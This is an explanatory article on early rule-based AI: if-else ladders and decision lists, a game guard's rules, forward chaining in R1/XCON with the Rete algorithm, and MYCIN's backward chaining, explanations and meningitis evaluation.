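# Expert systems and rule-based game opponents: if-then rules as an early form of artificial intelligence

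## If-then rules and the if-else ladder

Expert systems and rule-based game opponents are computer programs that follow if-then rules written by people. An expert system gives specialist advice, for instance to a doctor choosing a treatment or an engineer looking for a fault. A rule-based game opponent controls a character in a video game, such as a guard who hunts the player. From the 1960s to the 1990s, programs like these made up much of what people called artificial intelligence, the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that seem to require intelligence in people. The popular description of early AI as "just if-else" fits many game opponents fairly well but expert systems rather badly. The reason is what happens when a programmer puts rules in a fixed order.

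An if-then rule pairs a condition, such as "the player is visible", with an action to take or a conclusion to draw when the condition is true, such as "shoot" or "the battery is flat". Researchers often call this a production rule. In an if-else ladder, the program tests conditions in a fixed order, uses the response for the first one that is true, and skips the rest.

The computer scientist John McCarthy came to the ladder through chess. As McCarthy (1979) recalled in *History of Lisp*, he was writing routines for legal chess moves in 1957–58 and found the IF statement in Fortran, an early programming language, awkward to use. His first remedy was a function that took a test and two values and returned one of the values, but Fortran worked out both values before the function could choose between them. He wanted an expression that would compute only the value it needed. McCarthy (1960), in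 *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, gave the general form:

(p₁ → e₁, p₂ → e₂, …, pₙ → eₙ)

Each p is a test and each e is a value, and the whole expression means "if p₁ then e₁, otherwise if p₂ then e₂", and so on. Evaluation runs from left to right and stops at the first true test. One of McCarthy's examples is (2 < 1 → 4, 2 > 1 → 3, 2 > 1 → 2), which equals 3. The last test is also true, but evaluation stops before reaching it.

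McCarthy's expression has no value if every test is false. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) rules this out in its definition of a decision list, which is the formal name for a ladder that classifies cases. A decision list is a list of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), where each f is a test, each v is an answer, and the last f is always true. The answer for a case x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest number for which fⱼ(x) is true. Rivest allowed only the answers 0 and 1, but the definition also works with other answers.

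### A guard with four rules

Here is a small ladder for a guard in a game:

1. If health is below 20, flee.
2. Else, if the player is visible and the guard has ammunition, shoot.
3. Else, if the player is visible, charge.
4. Else, patrol.

When a guard with health 10 sees the player, the health test succeeds, so the guard flees. The program never checks the ammunition.

If the flee test is moved down to just above "patrol", the same guard, with the same health and the same view of the player, shoots if he has ammunition and charges if he has none. He flees only when the player is out of sight, when he has less reason to. Below "patrol", the flee test would never run, because patrolling has no condition.

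The conditions and actions are the same as before, but reordering the rules changed the judgement that survival comes before attack, which was expressed only in their order and not in any single rule. The charge rule also depends on order. It mentions only that the player is visible, but in the original ladder it applies only to a guard who also has health of at least 20 and no ammunition. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) explains in statistical terms that the list contains interactions between the facts it tests, even where no rule mentions them together, because a rule can apply only if every earlier condition was false.

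A guard's circumstances change during a fight, so the game has to run the ladder repeatedly. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, worked out this style of control for robots. His program for reaching a place has three rungs: if the robot is there, do nothing; else, if it is facing the place, move; else, rotate. Each action lasts only as long as its condition is the first true one. Nilsson writes the rules backward from the goal, so rotating tends to make the facing test true, and moving tends to make the arrival test true. If something knocks the robot off course, the facing test fails and the robot rotates again, so the program needs no separate rule for that case.

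Constant rechecking can cause dithering near a threshold. Suppose the guard slowly recovers health while fleeing. At 20 he turns back, takes a hit, drops to 18 and flees again. Nilsson assumed that his robots' conditions had some hysteresis to damp this dithering. Hysteresis here means a gap between the value that switches a condition on and the value that switches it off. A game designer could add such a gap by having the guard flee below 20 and return only above 40.

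### Four ways to write the same behaviour

The ladder is one of several ways to write down the guard's behavior. The most literal is a lookup table that lists the response to every possible situation. This guard's response depends on three yes-or-no facts, which combine into eight situations. The table below gives the response in each, for the original ladder and for the one with the flee test moved down.

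| Health below 20? | Player visible? | Ammunition? | Flee test first | Flee test last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | flee | shoot |
| yes | yes | no | flee | charge |
| yes | no | yes | flee | flee |
| yes | no | no | flee | flee |
| no | yes | yes | shoot | shoot |
| no | yes | no | charge | charge |
| no | no | yes | patrol | patrol |
| no | no | no | patrol | patrol |

The two ladders give different results in only two situations, and in both the guard is wounded and can see the player. The order of the lines in the table doesn't matter, since each situation matches exactly one line.

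A decision tree is a branching series of tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a final answer. The guard's tree might start with health. If his health is below 20, he flees. Otherwise, the tree tests whether the player is visible. If the player is not visible, the guard patrols. If the player is visible, the tree tests whether the guard has ammunition, and he shoots if he does and charges if he doesn't. Either answer in a tree can lead to more tests, whereas a successful test in a ladder always ends the sequence. A designer could also start this tree with visibility, but would then have to put a health test on both branches.

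The trees that Rivest defined check one fact at each branching point, while a rung of a ladder can check several at once, as the shoot rule does. He proved that any yes-or-no classification a tree can make with at most k tests in a row can also be written as a decision list with at most k facts per rung. Each path through the tree that ends in "yes" becomes one rung that checks for all the answers along that path, and the default at the bottom of the list answers "no". But when k is smaller than the number of facts available, some lists with k facts per rung have no equivalent tree of depth k.

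The last form is an unordered set of rules. Without an order to lean on, each rule has to state its own conditions in full:

- If health is below 20, flee.
- If health is at least 20, the player is visible and the guard has ammunition, shoot.
- If health is at least 20, the player is visible and the guard has no ammunition, charge.
- If health is at least 20 and the player is not visible, patrol.

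Even the final "else" has become a rule with conditions. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives a smaller example of the same conversion. The list "if x₁ then plus, else if x₂ then plus, else minus" becomes a set of rules whose last rule is "if neither x₁ nor x₂, then minus". The two plus rules can both apply at once, which is harmless because both give plus.

Decisions made by the longer rules are easier to explain. In the unordered set, the charge rule alone fully explains why the guard charged, whereas in the ladder one has to add that the flee and shoot tests failed. For this reason, *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) ranks sets above lists as explanations. But truly independent rules are hard to produce. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) found that most methods said to produce unordered rules leave an implicit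 order among them.

Deleting each "else" from the ladder's four short rules would make all four apply to a guard with health 10 who sees the player and has ammunition. Each rule would recommend a different action, so something outside the rules would have to select one. An expert system differs from the if-else ladder in that it uses a separate program to make this selection.

### How situations multiply

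Each new yes-or-no test doubles the number of situations, so n tests give 2ⁿ. Three tests give 8 situations, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. A designer who filled in one line of the lookup table every second without stopping would need about twelve days for twenty tests.

In 1989 two researchers argued in the same issue of *AI Magazine* about how much this matters. Some of their colleagues had proposed that a robot's designers could work out the right action for every situation beforehand and store the results in a table. Ginsberg (1989) replied in *Universal Planning* that the table would be impossibly large, and that compression would not generally make it small enough. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, so even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different tables. There are far fewer small circuits of logic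 gates, so most tables have no small circuit, and a typical one needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. Since an if-then-else is easy to build from gates, the conclusion also applies to if-else ladders.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the count applies to arbitrary tables, which are not the kind people care about. The same reasoning would prove vision impossible, given how many pixels an image has. Ginsberg's example of a hard case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! (362,880) possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies a stack of lettered blocks, and showed it working with 45 of them. Those blocks have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a decision circuit of 152 gates. When the block it needs is under a pile, it moves the top block to the table and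 repeats until the block is clear. The circuit does not need to represent which blocks were in the pile, because the actions are the same either way.

Blockhead's 152 gates rely on a separate visual part of the program, which finds blocks by their letters and keeps track of a few marked places, so the example makes the gates look slightly more capable than they are. But the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Ginsberg thought rough, precomputed responses were entirely reasonable for playing a video game, and he did not object to preparing for every likely situation. Chapman conceded that Pengi, an earlier program he had built with Philip Agre, could not recognize some kinds of novel situation.

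The guard's ladder is economical in the same way as Blockhead. Its flee rung covers four of the eight situations in one line, because ammunition and visibility don't matter to a guard who is going to run. With twenty yes-or-no facts, a first rung that tests just one of them would cover 524,288 situations. But any group of situations may contain an exception. If the guard is wounded and the only door is locked, the flee rung still applies, and the guard runs into the door. The designer can add a rule, "if health is below 20 and the exit is blocked, surrender", but must place it above the flee rung, or it will never run. Rivest described decision lists in the same way, with the exceptions near the top and the general pattern further down.

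"Flee when health is below 20" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but is not guaranteed to. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the word for any method or trick that improves a program's problem-solving, and accepted occasional failures if performance improved overall. He also warned against treating "heuristic" as the opposite of "foolproof", because an unreliable method may not help at all. Games showed the need for such shortcuts. Minsky quoted estimates that searching every path through checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and chess about 10¹²⁰. Expert systems applied the same idea to professional knowledge. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* calls production rules a popular way of capturing heuristics in these programs.

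### When the answer is "not known"

So far, every test has had a true or false result. This works in a game because the program holds the entire game world in memory and can read the player's position directly when it runs the guard's tests. A doctor is often still waiting for a laboratory result, so the answer to "Is the infection bacterial?" may be "not known".

An if-else ladder works badly when the answer to a test is "not known". Under McCarthy's rules, a conditional expression is undefined if an undefined test comes before the first true one. He was thinking mainly of calculations that never finish, but a missing fact near the top of a ladder also blocks every test below it. A programmer can avoid this by counting "not known" as "no", but then a guard who cannot tell whether the next room is empty behaves exactly like one who has checked and got the answer "no". Treating "not known"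 as a third answer is more careful, but three tests then give 27 situations instead of 8, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Probability offers a finer scale than three answers, with numbers from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Suppose the player is in the next room on 20 of 100 occasions. The prior probability that he is there, before the guard has any evidence about the present occasion, is 20/100, or 0.2. Suppose also that the guard hears a noise from that room on 16 of those 20 occasions and on 8 of the other 80. The player is there on 16 of the 24 occasions with a noise, so the conditional probability that he is there, given a noise, is 16/24, or about 0.67. This is easy to confuse with the probability of a noise given that the player is there, which is 16/20, or 0.8.

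## Expert systems that work forward from the facts

The separate program that selects among an expert system's rules is part of a production system. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe its three parts: a set of rules, a store of facts about the current case, and an interpreter. The store is usually called working memory. The interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, selects one and "fires" it, which means carrying out its actions. These typically add, change or delete facts, and the interpreter then starts again with the altered facts. Forward chaining is firing rules on known facts to get new facts until nothing more follows. The interpreter is one kind of inference engine, the general program that applies an expert system's stored knowledge.

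The logician Emil Post proposed production systems in 1943 as a general model of computation. In the simplest kind, each rule replaces one string of symbols with another. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used production systems to model human problem solving. In such models, working memory stands for a person's short-term memory and typically holds about seven items. Newell and Simon wrote in 1972 of a "strong premonition" that human thinking has this organization, but Davis and King considered the question open. Builders of expert systems didn't need to settle it because they wanted correct answers rather than humanlike mistakes. They let working memory grow to any size and valued rules mainly because rules are easy to add and change.

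Work on DENDRAL, one of the first programs to use production rules in this way, began at Stanford University in 1965. It identified the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules in a sample and records the masses of the fragments. DENDRAL generated structures that might account for the spectrum and tested them with rules about how molecules break. One rule, for estrogens, lists the bonds likely to break and the hydrogen atoms that then move from one fragment to another. The first version was ordinary procedural code, which proved so inflexible that the group rewrote all of it as rules.

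Newell, in his *Foreword* to a book about MYCIN, a later medical program from the same group, calls MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems, but notes that the group itself calls DENDRAL the original expert system. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that DENDRAL's rules were categorical, meaning that the conclusion held whenever the conditions did, while MYCIN's conclusions were usually uncertain.

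### Three rules and four facts

Suppose a mechanic's program has these rules:

- **Diagnose:** if the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, add "the battery is flat".
- **Charge:** if the battery is flat and the repair is undecided, add "charge the battery" and delete "the repair is undecided".
- **Replace:** if the battery is flat, the repair is undecided and the battery is more than five years old, add "replace the battery" and delete "the repair is undecided".

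Working memory starts with four facts: the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim, the battery is six years old, and the repair is undecided.

| Cycle | Rules that can fire | Rule selected | Change to working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagnose | Diagnose | adds "the battery is flat" |
| 2 | Charge, Replace | Replace | adds "replace the battery", deletes "the repair is undecided" |
| 3 | none | none | none, so the program stops |

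Charge and Replace cannot fire in the first cycle because working memory contains nothing about a flat battery until Diagnose has fired. Diagnose's conditions stay true after it fires, but the interpreter does not fire a rule twice on the same facts. Without that restriction, the interpreter could keep firing Diagnose forever.

If Replace did not delete "the repair is undecided" from working memory in the second cycle, Charge would fire in the third and the mechanic would get both recommendations.

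The program would give the same answer with its three rules in any order. In a ladder, Replace would have to come before Charge, or Replace would never run.

### Choosing among the rules that match

In the second cycle, the interpreter had to choose between Charge and Replace. Making this choice is called conflict resolution, and Davis and King list several methods for it. The interpreter can follow a fixed ranking of the rules, or a network that records which rules take precedence over which, as DENDRAL's did. It can also rank the facts and choose the rule that uses the most important one, or choose the rule that uses the newest fact, which keeps the program working on its latest findings. Or it can choose the most specific rule, as in the mechanic's program.

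Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, illustrate specificity with birds. One rule is that a bird can fly, and another is that a bird that is a penguin cannot. Both rules match a penguin, but the second is more specific because it uses more of the available information.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives the definition of specificity for OPS4, a production-system language developed at Carnegie Mellon University. OPS4 chooses one match over another if it uses all the same facts and at least one more. Replace beats Charge because it uses the flat battery, the undecided repair and the battery's age, while Charge uses only the first two. A rule that used three facts about the tires would not beat Charge on these grounds, even though it has more conditions, and the interpreter would need some other method to choose between them.

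OPS5, the next version of the language, combines several methods. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution*, it first discards any match that has already fired, then favors rules that use the most recent facts.

### Matching without starting over

The obvious way to find matching rules is to compare every condition with every fact on every cycle, but this is slow when a program has hundreds of rules and hundreds of facts. Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, cites systems that spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching. Charles Forgy, the principal designer of the OPS languages, created the Rete algorithm to reduce this work. It relies on most of working memory staying the same from one cycle to the next.

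Before the program runs, Rete turns the conditions of all the rules into a network of small tests. The first tests look at one fact at a time. Further down, joining nodes combine facts that together satisfy part of a rule and store these partial matches. Each rule has a final node that adds it to the list of rules ready to fire or removes it. Rules that need the same test share it. Only changes to working memory pass through the network.

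In the mechanic's program, Charge and Replace can share a joining node for "the battery is flat" and "the repair is undecided". At the start, this node stores "the repair is undecided". When Diagnose adds "the battery is flat", the new fact completes the pair and puts Charge on the list. The pair then passes to a second node, which has stored the battery's age since the start, and Replace joins the list too. The interpreter does not test the engine or headlights again. When Replace deletes "the repair is undecided", the deletion follows the same path and takes both rules off the list.

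The joining nodes also check that facts belong together. If the garage had two cars, a flat battery in one and an undecided repair on the other should not lead to a recommendation.

Forgy worked out how the time for one firing depends on the number of rules and facts. In the best case, it grows with the logarithm of the number of rules and does not depend on the number of facts. In the worst case, it grows in proportion to the number of rules and as a power of the number of facts. Rete also becomes inefficient if most of the facts change on every cycle, because the stored partial matches soon become useless. Forgy's paper is still first in Apache KIE's *Papers*, a reading list from an open-source project on rule engines and decision automation.

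### R1 and the VAX computer

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from many options, so most of the computer systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check every order for missing parts and work out where each component should go. John McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that Digital had tried several times to write a program for this job and failed. In December 1978, he and Michael Rychener, both of Carnegie Mellon, proposed a program made of rules. The manager responsible was not convinced enough to pay for it, so they offered to build a prototype first.

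R1, also known as XCON, took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing components, and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the system. A typical order contained about 90 components, out of some 420 that Digital supported for the machine. Each of the 420 had about eight relevant properties, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support, for a total of more than 3,300 pieces of information. R1 kept these in a separate database and copied them into working memory when its rules required them.

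One of R1's rules places power supplies. Its conditions are that R1 is currently assigning power supplies, a module already occupies a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has space for the corresponding supply, and a supply is available. Its action puts the supply in that space. Another rule covers unibus adaptors, which are modules that link the computer to a channel for peripheral devices. These need a particular voltage regulator, so the rule also requires that one be available, and its action installs both the supply and the regulator. Whenever the second rule matches, the first does too, but OPS4 picks the second because it is more specific. The space is then full, so the first rule no longer applies to it. If the order includes no suitable regulator, a third rule adds one.

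The prototype McDermott demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, so special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

Digital's experts could readily describe the usual steps, but they were poor at listing exceptions and noticed them only when R1 made a mistake. McDermott would then find the rule responsible and ask the expert what R1 should have done instead and how to recognize the situation. Sometimes he only had to copy the rule, add a condition and change the action. Because the copy was more specific than the original, OPS4 automatically selected it over the original. In other cases R1 also needed new rules to gather information it had not used before.

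In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's configurations for the 50 most recently booked orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these involved details too fine for the people who normally did the job to work out. Digital decided that R1 was good enough to replace human experts at this task and began using it regularly in January 1980.

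McDermott corrected the rules after each group of ten orders, so the test does not give a reliable error rate for the finished program. It also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. McDermott later described R1 at this stage as very inexperienced.

### A thousand steps

McDermott estimated that the task had about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. On 20 sample orders, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules, including those that produced the output, which agrees well with his estimate of the number of steps. The figure of three is less certain. In the 20 runs combined, each rule had about two different successors on average, which McDermott treated as a lower bound because other orders would have added more. His upper bound was eight, the average number of rules in a subtask, and he assumed a value of three, between the two bounds.

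Three free choices at each of 1,000 steps would give about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible routes. But Chapman's block-copying circuit showed that a huge number of cases does not always require a huge program. By April 1980, R1 had 772 rules, of which 480 contained knowledge about configuring computers. Most of the others produced output, did counting or ended subtasks. A single order used fewer than half of the rules. Of the rules that did not produce output, about a third fired on all of the 20 orders and another third on none.

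R1 rarely had to backtrack. At almost every step, its rules had enough information to choose an acceptable next move, and the subtasks came in an order that let each decision affect only decisions not yet made. The main exception was fitting modules into boxes along the unibus, because space and power were limited and the modules had to stay as close as possible to an ideal sequence. R1 tried the ideal sequence first, then slightly worse ones, then any that would fit. If none fit, it added another box to the order. Its first attempt worked on 18 of the 20 sample orders, and the other two needed three attempts each. Each failed attempt took about 281 rule firings.

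### Order without a ladder

McDermott added some 500 rules to R1 in five months without having to find a place for each one in a sequence, because a rule's conditions determined when it could fire. Davis and King point out that, because rules are independent in this way, many production systems still behave fairly sensibly after someone removes a few of them, whereas removing a procedure from a conventional program generally cripples it.

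In the simplest production systems, the interpreter goes through the rules in a fixed order, fires the first one that matches, and starts again, which amounts to running a ladder repeatedly. Newell used ordered rules to simulate an experiment in which people memorized a few symbols and then had to say whether another symbol was among them. Some of his simulations behaved very differently even though they differed only in the order of two rules.

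The preference for specific rules puts Replace ahead of Charge, as a careful programmer would in a ladder. The interpreter derives this order from the facts that the rules use, so nobody has to maintain it by hand. Rules about unrelated facts have no order between them.

R1's subtasks impose a stricter sequence than this. The program checks the customer's order for problems, fills the main cabinets, fills the unibus boxes, assigns panels, lays out the system on the floor, and chooses the cables. These stages contain smaller subtasks, with about eight rules each on average. A fact in working memory names the current subtask, and every rule has two conditions that prevent it from firing in any other. A rule with only those two conditions closes the subtask. Every other rule in the subtask is more specific, so this one fires only when none of the others apply, like the final "else" of a ladder.

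McDermott considered this sequencing essential to R1's method because it made backtracking rare. Davis and King were warier of using facts in working memory to control which rule comes next. They accepted a marker that describes a recognizable state of the task and makes a whole group of rules eligible. A marker that exists only to trigger one rule is really a procedure call, and they took frequent use of such markers as a sign that the problem might not suit production rules. R1 does well by this standard because its subtasks came from the way the experts approached the job, and within each subtask the facts still determine which rule fires.

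A fixed sequence of steps is easier to follow than a set of rules. Davis and King compare a five-line procedure for adding two digits with a five-rule production system that does the same thing. The loop is easy to see in the procedure, but to find it in the rules, a reader has to keep track of everything in working memory and check every rule on each cycle. The OPS4 rules in R1 also looked so little like English that Digital's experts needed someone to translate them. OPS5 made the rules easier to read by letting programmers refer to a property by name, such as "voltage", instead of by its position in a list. Even so, the people Digital hired to maintain R1 took about three months, on average, to become proficient in it.

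## Expert systems that work backward from a question

R1 had the customer's complete order before it fired its first rule, but a doctor often has to start treating an infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. A program that advises the doctor must therefore work out which missing facts are worth asking for. Backward chaining does this by starting from a question, looking for rules that could answer it, and then seeking the facts those rules need.

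The mechanic's program could run this way too. To find out whether the battery is flat, it would look up Diagnose and ask whether the engine turns. If the engine did turn, the rule would fail and the program would not need to ask about the headlights. It would not ask how old the battery is either, because only Replace uses that fact.

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, worked backward from the question of how to treat the patient. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), gives two reasons for building it. Its developers wanted to help doctors, who frequently chose the wrong antibiotics. The developers also wanted to know whether rules alone could support expert work in a field as complex as medicine, since DENDRAL had kept much of its knowledge in ordinary procedures.

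### Facts and rules about an infection

MYCIN stored each fact as the value of an object's attribute. In "the gram stain of organism 1 is negative", the object is organism 1, the attribute is its gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups), and the value is "negative". The objects could be the patient, samples grown in the laboratory, organisms found in those samples, drugs, or operations. As Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System*, MYCIN arranged them in a tree that recorded which organism came from which sample. If a patient had three samples from different parts of the body, a rule about an organism could use the tree to find that organism's sample.

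An early version of MYCIN's Rule 037 has four conditions: the program does not know the organism's identity for certain, the gram stain is negative, the organism is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, meaning it grows in oxygen. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to +1 that MYCIN uses to represent how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion.

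Every rule had this form. The conditions all had to hold, although a single condition could offer alternatives, such as "the organism is a rod or a coccus". Anything more complicated required several rules. "If A, and either B or both C and D, then E" became one rule with conditions A and B, and another with A, C and D. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

### From a goal to a question for the doctor

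Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, did the backward chaining by calling each other. MONITOR checked the conditions of one rule in order. When a condition depended on an attribute whose value was unknown, MONITOR called FINDOUT, which looked up all the rules that draw conclusions about that attribute and passed each one to MONITOR. Those rules had conditions of their own, so MONITOR might call FINDOUT again, and so on until the program reached facts it already had or a question it had to ask the doctor.

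FINDOUT asked the doctor for laboratory results, such as the name of an organism, before trying any rules, because the doctor might already have a report. It used the rules only if the doctor didn't know. For other facts, it tried the rules first and asked only if they gave no answer. One such fact was whether an organism was a contaminant that had got into the sample by accident, which even a doctor has to infer.

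Each consultation began with a single goal rule, which recommends a treatment if some organism requires one. To check that condition, MYCIN applied Rule 090, under which an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. Five more rules dealt with significance, including one under which an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. MYCIN had no rules for inferring where a sample came from, so it asked the user.

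Identifying the organism took a longer chain. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give part of one from an actual consultation:

1. The goal is the identity of organism 1. The program asks the doctor, then turns to its rules about identity.
2. Rule 009 would point to *Neisseria*, but it requires a round bacterium and this one is a rod. The rule fails.
3. Rule 003 compares the organism with known members of its category, so the program needs the category.
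4. Rule 037 can supply the category. This later version of the rule also requires that the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital. The program already has the other facts it needs: the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen.
5. No rule draws conclusions about where the patient caught the infection, so the program asks the doctor.

In this case Rule 037 succeeded and supplied the category, which allowed Rule 003 to suggest identities.

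The doctor could also answer "unknown". MYCIN then skipped the rule that needed the fact and tried the next one, so a missing fact did not block the other rules the way it can in a ladder.

### Rules without an "else"

MYCIN's designers wanted to be able to add and change rules separately, so they did not link them in a decision tree. When someone added a rule, the program put its name on the list for the attribute in the rule's conclusion, and FINDOUT could use the rule from then on. Nobody had to specify how the new rule related to the others. Shortliffe notes that the order of names on these lists was arbitrary and did not affect the program's advice.

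The first version of MYCIN allowed a rule to have an "else" clause, which gave a conclusion to draw if the conditions were known to be false. The designers removed these clauses because rule writers seldom used them and could express the same thing without them. An expert in this field would have little use for "else" because learning that an organism is not a gram-negative rod rules out some possibilities but does not identify the right one.

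MYCIN differed most clearly from a ladder in that it tried every rule on the list and combined their evidence, rather than stopping at the first rule that succeeded. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues describe, Rule 021 brought the certainty factor for *E. coli* to 0.47, Rule 084 raised it to 0.55, and Rule 003 to 0.74. MYCIN ended with eight possible identities for the organism, with *Bacteroides* close behind *E. coli* at 0.70. R1 needed conflict resolution because installing one power supply used up the space for another. MYCIN could apply two rules about an organism's identity because neither prevented the other from being applied.

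Considering each organism separately also kept the number of rules small. MYCIN stored the names of 120 organisms, and a treatment might have to cover about six of them. There are more than three billion ways to choose six organisms from 120, but the program never had to list these combinations. It collected evidence for and against each organism, then chose a treatment to cover the likely ones. Only 25 of the 120 had rules linking them directly to evidence. For the rest, MYCIN used tables of their properties or the results of earlier samples.

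According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, forward chaining would have led to the same conclusions, but backward chaining was preferable because it is simple and limits the program's questions to those that bear on a goal. The chapter expresses some surprise that such a simple, well-known method was enough for expert-level reasoning.

### Answering WHY and HOW

According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan thought doctors would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. Storing the rules as data made these explanations possible. MYCIN's rules used about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it could apply into English. It also recorded the consultation as a tree, which showed each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether they had succeeded.

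When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in a hospital, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program moved one step up the tree and explained that it was trying to determine the organism's category. It listed the three conditions of Rule 037 that it had already established, the one still in doubt, and the conclusion it would draw. If the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved up another step, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

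The HOW command went down the tree instead. The doctor could ask how MYCIN had established that the organism grows with or without oxygen, and the program would cite Rule 027. When the doctor asked how it had established that the gram stain was negative, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

After the consultation, the doctor could ask why MYCIN had *not* reached some conclusion. The program found the rules that could have led to that conclusion and reported which of their conditions had failed. It could also answer general questions about its rules. Asked when it decides that an organism is a contaminant, it listed ten rules and offered to print them. It interpreted such questions by matching them against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words.

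A ladder of if-then tests written as ordinary code could record which tests had succeeded, but a program can list every rule about contaminants only if it can search its rules as well as run them. MYCIN's explanations were also useful because they showed the actual rules it had used to reach its conclusions.

### The meningitis study

Advice on antibiotics is hard to test because specialists disagree about the right treatment. The group's first two evaluations of MYCIN each used 15 cases of bacteria in the blood, and the specialists reviewing them approved about 75% of its advice both times. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why these results were hard to interpret. Nobody knew what score a good doctor would get. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

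The third evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It used ten past cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases to be varied and difficult. Each case had ten prescribers: MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training), a medical student, and the doctors who had actually treated the patient. MYCIN and the Stanford prescribers worked from the same written summaries. The people could consult any reference books and had no time limit.

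Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program. Yu and colleagues counted a prescription as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his or her own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
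|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, and its 65% is more impressive next to the faculty's 55.5%. The doctors who treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they did it by prescribing freely. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which sometimes counted against it. In all three cases where most of the evaluators did not approve of its treatment, it had prescribed penicillin and at least half of them preferred a combination of two drugs.

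The study supports the claim that MYCIN's choices were comparable to those of specialists on difficult cases, but it is too small to show that MYCIN was better. MYCIN led the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, and those 80 ratings were eight opinions on its prescription for each of only ten patients, not 80 separate tests of the program. One patient with tuberculosis accounted for five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable organism, so replacing a single case could have changed the last column considerably. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but the low scores of the student and the resident contributed to it.

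Yu and colleagues called the small number of cases the main limitation of their study, and said the evaluators did not have time for many more. They also reported that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence. But the evaluation started from summaries that people had already prepared. It could not show whether doctors would take the time to answer MYCIN's questions or follow its advice, and Yu and colleagues wanted further studies in a clinical setting.

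The group had planned from the beginning to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but never did, and the program never went into use there. They retired its knowledge base on infectious diseases in 1978, the year before the study appeared.

### Rules without reasons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. In April, he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he wrote an essay about why he found one of MYCIN's simplest rules so hard to understand. The rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct.

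The rule exists because tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that a doctor who knows this reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if the infection might kill the child and the drug would stop it. MYCIN had only the rule, so it could not give the reason behind it when a user asked WHY.

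MYCIN also did not distinguish between kinds of rule. Some of its rules rested on definitions, some on causes, and some on ordinary facts about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant, but all had the same if-then form.

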